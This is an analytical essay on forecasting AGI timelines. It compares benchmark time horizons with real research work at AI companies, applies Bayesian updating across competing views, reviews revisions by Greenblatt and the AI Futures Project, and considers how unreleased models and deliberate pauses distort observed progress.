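OpenAI had published an earlier set of figures in September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). It said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 12-minute horizon because an intern can sometimes finish a three-day task without being able to finish four out of five such tasks alone. People had also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months.

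### How much of the gap is real

Naam addresses three objections to his comparison, including that the ECI may be the wrong measure. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 25 ECI points at five points a doubling, so an error of a few points in a model's score would not remove it. The conversion into hours is a bigger worry. Ratios like 133 depend on extrapolation, because an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours normally goes with a 50% horizon of more than 100 hours, and METR's older suite could measure reliably only up to 16 hours.

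Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in the comparison. To account for the whole gap, its agents would have to be five doublings better, or about 20 months ahead at a four-month doubling time. That is hard to believe when an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model together top the ECI. Naam complains that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic has reported that by August Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research, up from less than 1% six months earlier. According to The Rundown AI, "leading" means doing most of a task from a broad request under supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. The figure therefore can't be converted into a time horizon.

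The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, such as making a bad idea work, whereas METR mostly uses tasks that people have completed. If a fifth of the tasks at OpenAI were impossible, the October success rates on the rest would be 58% and 44%, which imply an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes instead of 16. The 33-fold gap would then shrink to about 12-fold.

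The two sets of data may also measure human time differently. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, while OpenAI had an AI classifier estimate how long a person would need. If those estimates are for a researcher who knows the code and works three times as fast as a newcomer, the gap would shrink by another factor of three, to about fourfold. Nobody has published the data needed to make either correction, so the true ratio could be anywhere from a few to several dozen. Even at the low end, benchmark horizons overstate how much work AI can do without help.

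### Learning on the job

One explanation for the gap is that employees improve with experience and AI does not. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described spending more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with the show. They were mediocre at short, self-contained jobs such as tidying transcripts and picking clips. A human editor might start at a similar level but would notice small mistakes and learn what the audience likes. A model can pick up some preferences during a session but loses them when it ends.

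Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. No student would learn to play that way, however good the notes were. He therefore expected that if AI progress stopped in 2025, fewer than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear. He gave even odds that AI would handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and the same odds that it would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

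METR's tests are poorly suited to detecting this weakness. The people whose times serve as the human baseline are new to the task, so the AI is at no disadvantage for lacking months of experience with it. A model could reach a very long time horizon on such tasks and still be no better in its sixth month on a job than on its first day.

Ryan Greenblatt replied that the difference is one of degree. People notice when something went well and adjust, and reinforcement learning could do the same for AI. Greenblatt thought current models are worse than people at judging their own work and need more examples to learn from, but are improving on both counts. Greenblatt also expected AI to automate AI research before it could learn from experience as efficiently as the best people. In another reply, an *AI 2027* forecaster gave even odds that AI would learn on the job by the end of 2028, expecting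 automated research to have sped up progress by then.

Patel's later position is close to these replies. In November 2026, he still thought that models lack basic learning abilities, and said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot be his video editor. But he expected superintelligence by 2030, because he thought AI research has enough checkable results for AI to automate it even without those abilities. He imagined automated research making as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and producing human-like general ability as one of the results.

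The two positions are consistent, but the second holds only if AI research depends less on accumulated experience than video editing does. Some AI research clearly depends on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. OpenAI's researchers also criticised their agents' judgement about research.

### What a gap does to a forecast

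If benchmark horizons are always the same multiple of horizons on real work, a steady-progress forecast slips by a fixed amount:

delay = doubling time × log₂(ratio)

A 33-fold gap adds 20 months at a four-month doubling time and 35 months at a seven-month one. In the earlier example of a 2,000-hour target, the date moves from April 2029 to December 2030 at the faster pace, and from January 2031 to December 2033 at the slower one. A fourfold gap adds only 8 or 14 months. These delays assume that the pace holds. They would be longer if growth in computing power slowed around 2030.

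A growing gap is a bigger problem because it means AI is improving more slowly at real work than the benchmarks suggest. The next table shows how long OpenAI's agents would take to reach a 2,000-hour horizon, starting from their October figures.

| Success rate | Horizon in October 2026 | Doublings needed | Wait at a 4-month doubling | Wait at the pace of March–October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 hours | 9.8 | 39 months | 49 months |
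| 80% | 16 minutes | 12.8 | 51 months | 20 years |

Seven months of data can't justify a 20-year forecast, especially since the 80% pace depends heavily on the shape of the curve. But a forecaster who expects steady progress and thinks AGI must be reliable should care much more about that pace than about the next time horizon on METR's chart.

AI's weakness at making coffee or editing video doesn't undermine a late-acceleration forecast, so long as AI can do AI research. OpenAI's data are a problem for this view because they show weakness at AI research itself, though the weakness is uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeed at 79% of jobs that involve checking on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a trained model.

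Agents can also speed up research long before they are reliable. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and delegating it and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher then has to do the whole task. At OpenAI's March success rate of 23%, delegating makes the researcher about 1.07 times as fast on average. The speedup rises to 1.4 times at October's 46%, and would be 2.7 times at 80%. The gap between benchmarks and real work therefore delays the acceleration but doesn't rule it out, unless failures are so hard to spot that checking takes as long as doing the work.

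An experiment suggests that newer models help with at least some research. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. But a program's running time is easy to measure, so this is the kind of task where benchmarks should be most trustworthy.

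Choosing what to work on is a harder test, and OpenAI's September figures show agents doing very little high-level planning. That may be starting to change. In the November interviews, according to The Rundown AI, researchers said that the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed had come from people, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra.

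## How to revise a forecast when unsure which view is right

Most forecasters give some weight to steady progress, some to late acceleration and some to the possibility that AGI needs an idea nobody has had yet. New data can change the weight each view deserves, the date it implies, or both. People often confuse these two revisions because both lead to a new date for AGI.

### Changing the weights

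Bayes' theorem gives the rule for the weights. The forecaster multiplies each view's old weight by the chance that the view gave to what happened, then rescales the results to add up to 100%:

new weight = (old weight × chance the view gave to the result) / (sum of these products over all views)

The numbers in this example are invented. At the end of a year, before looking at that year's benchmark scores, a forecaster gives 40% to steady progress, 40% to late acceleration and 20% to a missing idea. The table shows the probability of three possible results under each view, and the forecaster's revised weights after each result.

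| Pace that year | Chance if progress is steady | Chance if it accelerates late | Chance if an idea is missing | New weights, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On trend | 70% | 50% | 60% | 47%, 33%, 20% |
| Double the trend | 5% | 25% | 5% | 15%, 77%, 8% |
| Slower, or something else | 25% | 25% | 35% | 37%, 37%, 26% |

For the on-trend year, the products are 0.28, 0.20 and 0.12, which add up to 0.60, and 0.28 is 47% of that.

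An ordinary year barely separates the views, because it was quite likely under all three. It favours steady progress over late acceleration by only 1.4 to 1. A doubled pace favours late acceleration by 5 to 1, so almost five ordinary years would be needed to cancel one doubled year. The table's 50% chance of an ordinary year under late acceleration assumes that AI was not yet doing much of the research. If AI was already doing most of it, a late-acceleration forecaster should have thought an ordinary year much less likely. Lowering the 50% to 20% (and raising the other figures in its column to match) cuts the weight on late acceleration to 17% after an ordinary year.

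The reason for a doubled pace matters as much as the doubling. Under the steady-progress view, a doubling had a 5% chance, which might consist of 1% for a doubling caused by AI's own research and 4% for one caused by something else, such as hiring. The missing-idea view's 5% might divide the same way, and late acceleration's 25% into 20% and 5%. The weight on late acceleration then rises to 93% if AI's research caused the doubling, but only to 45% if something else did.

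Measurements of pace are also uncertain. A forecaster who is 70% sure that the pace doubled, and otherwise thinks the year was ordinary, should average the two sets of weights in that proportion, which puts late acceleration at 64% instead of 77%. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had become 1.9 times as fast needs a similar discount because other reasonable assumptions gave figures as low as 1.1.

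### Changing the dates

The same invented forecaster also wants to know the chance of AGI by the end of 2030.

| Pace that year | If progress is steady | If it accelerates late | If an idea is missing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 50% | 50% | 20% | 44% |
| On trend | 55% | 45% | 20% | 45% |
| Double the trend | 80% | 80% | 20% | 75% |
| Slower, or something else | 30% | 30% | 20% | 27% |

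An ordinary year hardly changes the overall chance of AGI by a given date, because two changes cancel out. The steady-progress date becomes a little more secure because the trend has held for another year, while the late-acceleration date moves later because the speed-up has not appeared.

A doubled pace raises the overall chance from 44% to 75%. If the forecaster changed only the weights on the two views, it would rise to 48%. Almost all of the increase comes from bringing each view's date forward, because steady progress and late acceleration started with the same 50% chance. Choosing between the views matters more when their dates differ. If the forecaster had given AGI by 2030 only a 10% chance under steady progress, changing the weights alone would have raised the overall chance from 28% to 42%.

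A forecast should equal the average of the forecasts that might replace it, weighted by how likely each one is. Before seeing the data, the forecaster in this example gave a 60% chance to an on-trend year, 13% to a doubled pace and 27% to the rest. Weighted by those chances, the three later forecasts average 44%, the same as the starting forecast. Anyone who would move the AGI date earlier after a fast year must therefore be willing to move it later after a slow one. A forecaster whose date only moves in one direction has probably made a mistake.

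### What counts as evidence for each view

| Evidence | Steady-progress view | Late-acceleration view | Missing-idea view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level reached | Shortens the distance left | Matters mainly if AI gets closer to automating research | Says little about the date |
| Pace over a year | Sets the date directly | Weak evidence until AI does much of the research | Matters only if it brings money or people to the search |
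| Change of pace | Counts against the view if it lasts and no new method explains it | Supports the view if it comes when forecast | Says little about the date |
| Cause of the change | Hiring, bigger models or a new training method all fit | AI's own research fits best | A new kind of algorithm fits best |
| A missing ability appears | Makes the benchmarks more trustworthy | Brings the date forward if research needs the ability | Counts against the view if present methods produced it; brings AGI closer if a new idea did |

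Evidence is most useful when forecasters say beforehand what they expect to see. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay written before OpenAI released its o3 model, describes a slow path and a fast path to AGI, which it defines as AI that could cheaply replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. On the slow path, AI makes researchers only about twice as productive, and AGI has not arrived by 2035. Even on the fast path, according to the essay, AGI before the end of 2028 is hard to imagine without several lucky breakthroughs.

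According to the essay, the most important sign is how much AI speeds up AI research, but people outside the companies might not be able to see this, so the essay also lists public signs of the fast path. These include reasoning methods that work on problems without clear right answers, agents that people use for longer and longer tasks, and yearly breakthroughs as big as the first reasoning models. By late 2026 the evidence was mixed. Kwa's central estimate of labour uplift from coding agents, 2.5, was already slightly above the slow path's limit. But according to the essay, the fast path would probably need AI that keeps learning as it works, and Patel's complaint that models can't do this still applied in November.

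Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* does something similar with a single forecast. It makes Anthropic's prediction more precise and describes the progress that would have to come first, so people can judge the prediction before 2027. Redwood Research thought it unlikely to come true.

### Greenblatt's revisions

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research revised timeline forecasts in both directions within a year. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. In August 2025, Greenblatt lowered these to 15% and 45%.

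Time horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, faster than the historical rate of about every 210 days. But Greenblatt had thought large jumps quite plausible, and none had happened. For AI to do month-long tasks at 80% reliability by the start of 2028, horizons would have to double every 96 days, but Greenblatt expected them to double every 170. Most ways of reaching full automation before 2028 now seemed to need a breakthrough that made progress faster than the trend.

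This revision was mainly about acceleration. Lowering the chance of very early automation from 25% to 15% treats the evidence as about two to one against it. The chance of automation between 2029 and 2033 rose from 25% to 30%, so half of the ten points taken from the early years went to this period and half to dates after 2033. Greenblatt saw a reasonable case that the year's evidence should have raised the chance for 2033, because it made the trend more trustworthy. The same evidence should have made someone who had put even odds on AGI by 2027 less confident, and led someone who had expected progress to stall after GPT-4 to move their date closer.

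The second revision came in early 2026, when Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised Greenblatt's chance of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both beaten Greenblatt's expectations. Some models always do better than expected, so those two results alone would have been little reason to revise, but Opus 4.6 then beat expectations too. Greenblatt had also seen AI complete software projects that would take people months, as long as the AI could easily check its own work. Greenblatt had expected time horizons on such projects to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they were about 20 times as long.

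Redwood Research also gives reasons for caution. AI's judgement was improving much more slowly than its other skills, and most AI research is not easy and cheap to check. When Greenblatt had AI try to improve something in AI research that people had already optimised well, the AI made only between a few days' and just over a week's worth of progress, mostly because it chose poorly which ideas to pursue.

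The new evidence slightly more than doubled the odds of early automation, which roughly cancelled the August revision. The August revision was still reasonable, because it followed from a specific expectation that had failed. But a forecast can depend heavily on when it is made. In August, horizons seemed to have doubled about every four and a half months during 2025. By early 2026, Greenblatt put the doubling time for 2025 at about three and a half months.

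### The AI Futures Project's revisions

When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* (2025), they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later. The table shows how two members of the team changed their forecasts during 2026.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
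| April | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the April change. Kokotajlo lowered the estimated doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered it to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Opus 4.6 that an 80% horizon of one year, rather than three, now seemed enough for the Automated Coder.

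Each change's effect is easiest to see on a constant trend, though the team's own model has steepening growth. With ten doublings left, the faster pace shortens the wait by 15 months. Cutting the target from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or about six more months. Neither change is much evidence about which view is right. A steady-progress forecaster who saw the same data could have made both changes, and would also have moved the date more than a year earlier.

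The team can also test a late-acceleration forecast by comparing events with the path in the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, with more data, they put the pace at about 75%.

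The 65% average combines benchmark scores, revenue and data-centre construction, all of which can grow quickly without any feedback loop. Uplift from AI is the measure that best separates late acceleration from steady progress, and by the team's own scoring in February it was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. On this evidence, the late-acceleration view was doing much worse than the average suggests.

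In November, METR's report seemed to reverse this. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. If both figures are right, AI's contribution went from far behind the scenario to well ahead of it in nine months, but it is at least as likely that one of the measurements was poor.

Under the team's model, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings. Such an unlikely result should lower confidence in the model. To use invented numbers again, a forecaster might start out 90% sure of a model under which the result had a 4% chance, and leave 10% for unknown alternatives under which it had a 20% chance. Multiplying each pair gives 0.036 and 0.020. The first is 64% of their sum, so confidence in the model falls from 90% to 64%.

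Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in the model but could not reach strong conclusions about what had gone wrong. They also continued to use it, but kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In those futures, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) was February 2027. That date deserves less trust than the model's usual forecasts, because it relies on a small and unusual subset of simulations from a model whose prediction had just been far off. When the team also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the dates became later.

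### When both kinds of forecast give the same year

The case for 2027 is based on that model and on several simple projections by Lifland and colleagues that leave out any further speed-up from automation.

| Method | Includes further speed-up from automation? | Date of the SAR |
|---|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing research directions, extended in a straight line | No | July or September 2027 |
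| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | No | late 2027 |
| Labour uplift reported by staff, growing exponentially | No | mid-2028 |
| The team's full model, matched to METR's estimate | Yes | February 2027 |

Someone who expects today's pace to continue and someone who expects it to rise can therefore both forecast the SAR for 2027. They agree because the SAR now seems close, and the choice of view matters less for closer targets. In the example from the start, where AI gains 10 points a year, closing a gap of 100 points takes ten years at a constant pace and just under four and a half years if the pace rises by half each year. Closing a gap of 20 points takes 24 months at the constant pace and 20 months at the rising one.

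But the projections without further acceleration assume that the recent faster pace will last. The straight-line projection starts from September 2026 and covers 10 to 12 months of progress at that pace. If the pace proves temporary and progress falls back to half of it, the same distance takes 20 to 24 months, which puts the SAR between May and September 2028. Each new model from Anthropic is therefore evidence about the steady-progress date, even for a forecaster who doesn't consider feedback loops.

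The agreement also extends only to the SAR, which is not AGI. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's report is evidence about the automation of AI research, but not about how quickly automated research would lead to AI that beats experts in every field. Many people with late forecasts expect that second step to be slow because AI would need data from outside AI research, so they could accept everything METR found and still expect AGI to take many years. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, which requires the second step to be short.

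Davidson also separated these questions. He revised his view strongly towards early automation of AI research, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards, and added that many people had overlooked the second revision. A forecaster who changes the date of the SAR but nothing after it has used only part of the evidence.

A forecaster can expect AGI early without expecting sudden jumps. Paul Christiano argued for years that progress towards powerful AI would be gradual, yet in an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down.

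### Updating late and overreacting

Mowshowitz thought many people should have revised their forecasts months before METR's report, and wrote that the new forecasts "feel like people fixing their failure to update previously". Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar pace of internal progress, and Mowshowitz asked what people had expected METR to find.

The charge has some merit, because even good evidence should change a forecast little if the forecaster already expected it. In the invented example, a forecaster who was already 70% sure of a doubling gave late acceleration a weight of 64%. If an independent investigation makes that forecaster 90% sure, the weight rises only to 73%. The same investigation would raise the weight by 40 points, from 33% to 73%, for a forecaster who had ignored the companies' statements.

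Some of the jump was reasonable, though. AI companies gain from appearing to be ahead, and part of their evidence came from staff surveys that METR had criticised. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues had noted that some company researchers they respected expected automated research even sooner than they did. They gave this only a little weight, because many other researchers expected it later. An outside team with access to internal data provides better evidence than the opinions of either group of researchers. The redactions are a reason to give that evidence less weight, but it still deserves some.

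Tadepalli argues nearly the opposite, that people are revising too quickly. He first wrote an explanation of METR's report that largely endorsed its findings, but later became less comfortable with it. METR had ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as a major cause, but Tadepalli thinks more computing power for experiments probably contributed, which would weaken the evidence for a feedback loop. In the invented example, late acceleration has a 93% probability if AI caused the doubling and 45% if something else did, so a forecaster who considers the two explanations equally likely should give it about 69%.

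Mowshowitz, who also worried about overreaction, put the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. That worry is compatible with the charge that others updated late, because someone can revise a forecast too little for months and then too much in a week. In both cases the mistake is to treat one report as the moment when the facts changed, although the acceleration had been building for about a year.

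### Unreleased models

Public scores cover released models, which are usually behind what companies have built. According to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese report on METR's appendix, an unreleased Anthropic model that finished training in September or October scored 178.6 on the AECI. The best public model it lists, Opus 5.5, scored 174.5. The difference equals less than two months of progress at the recent pace of about 29 points a year, or three and a half months at the older pace of 14 points a year.

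A constant delay between training and release does little harm. It lowers the level that outsiders see but leaves the slope alone. A changing delay distorts the pace:

pace outsiders see = true pace × (1 − growth in the delay, in years per year)

If the delay between training and release grows from two months to five during a year, the public chart shows only nine months of progress for that year. A true doubling of the pace then looks like a speed-up of 1.5 times, which outsiders might attribute to a good year. Conversely, a company that starts releasing models sooner after training will seem to accelerate even if its research has not sped up.

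The delay matters more on the late-acceleration view. If research is running at twice its former speed, the same two-month delay leaves twice as much progress off the public chart. Companies may also have more reason to hold back a model that is very good at AI research, so the chart could be least reliable when the feedback loop starts.

### Deliberate pauses

Companies sometimes slow down on purpose. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. One commenter wondered whether Anthropic had finished training one set of models and was moving on to the next stage as usual. Outsiders cannot check whether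 that is what happened.

If the next model arrives six weeks late, a year's progress will look about 12% slower than it was. A steady-progress forecaster who didn't correct for this would lengthen the doubling time from four months to four and a half. With seven doublings to go, the six-week delay would then make the forecast date almost four months later. It is better to subtract the six weeks from the elapsed time before measuring the pace, then add them to the forecast date once.

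Even six weeks may be too much to add. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days because other research continues, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

A different kind of pause should have a larger effect. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones, and Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that if every improvement to a model had to wait 60 to 90 days, the SAR would arrive about two months later and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about three and a half to five months later. With a 14-day wait for every improvement, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These rules slow the feedback loop, so they matter much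 more on the late-acceleration view. If people are still doing most of the research, keeping the newest model out of it for two months delays progress little.

Pauses also give forecasters an excuse, since someone who expected acceleration in 2027 and did not see it could always blame a delay. The excuse is easier to judge if the forecaster says in advance how long each pause should delay progress. A delay of a few days or weeks cannot explain a whole year without acceleration.

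The reason for a slowdown can also be evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete stop but argues that AI companies need to slow down because AI is passing human abilities in one field after another. He also thinks AI might soon be able to build its own successors without human help. A slow year caused by such fears is very different evidence from a slow year caused by disappointing training runs, though the two could look the same on a chart. Amodei was arguing for new laws, so the essay is only weak evidence about what Anthropic has seen internally.

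Published forecasts often leave out pauses. Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that nobody deliberately slows progress down. To estimate when AGI will arrive, a forecaster has to account for the chance that somebody does. In a last invented example, AGI by 2030 has a 75% chance without a serious slowdown and a 50% chance with one, and a slowdown has a 40% chance of happening. The overall chance is then 65%. If progress is slow one year because companies paused, the forecaster should mainly raise the 40%, and should lower the 75% only if progress was also slow while the companies were working at full speed.
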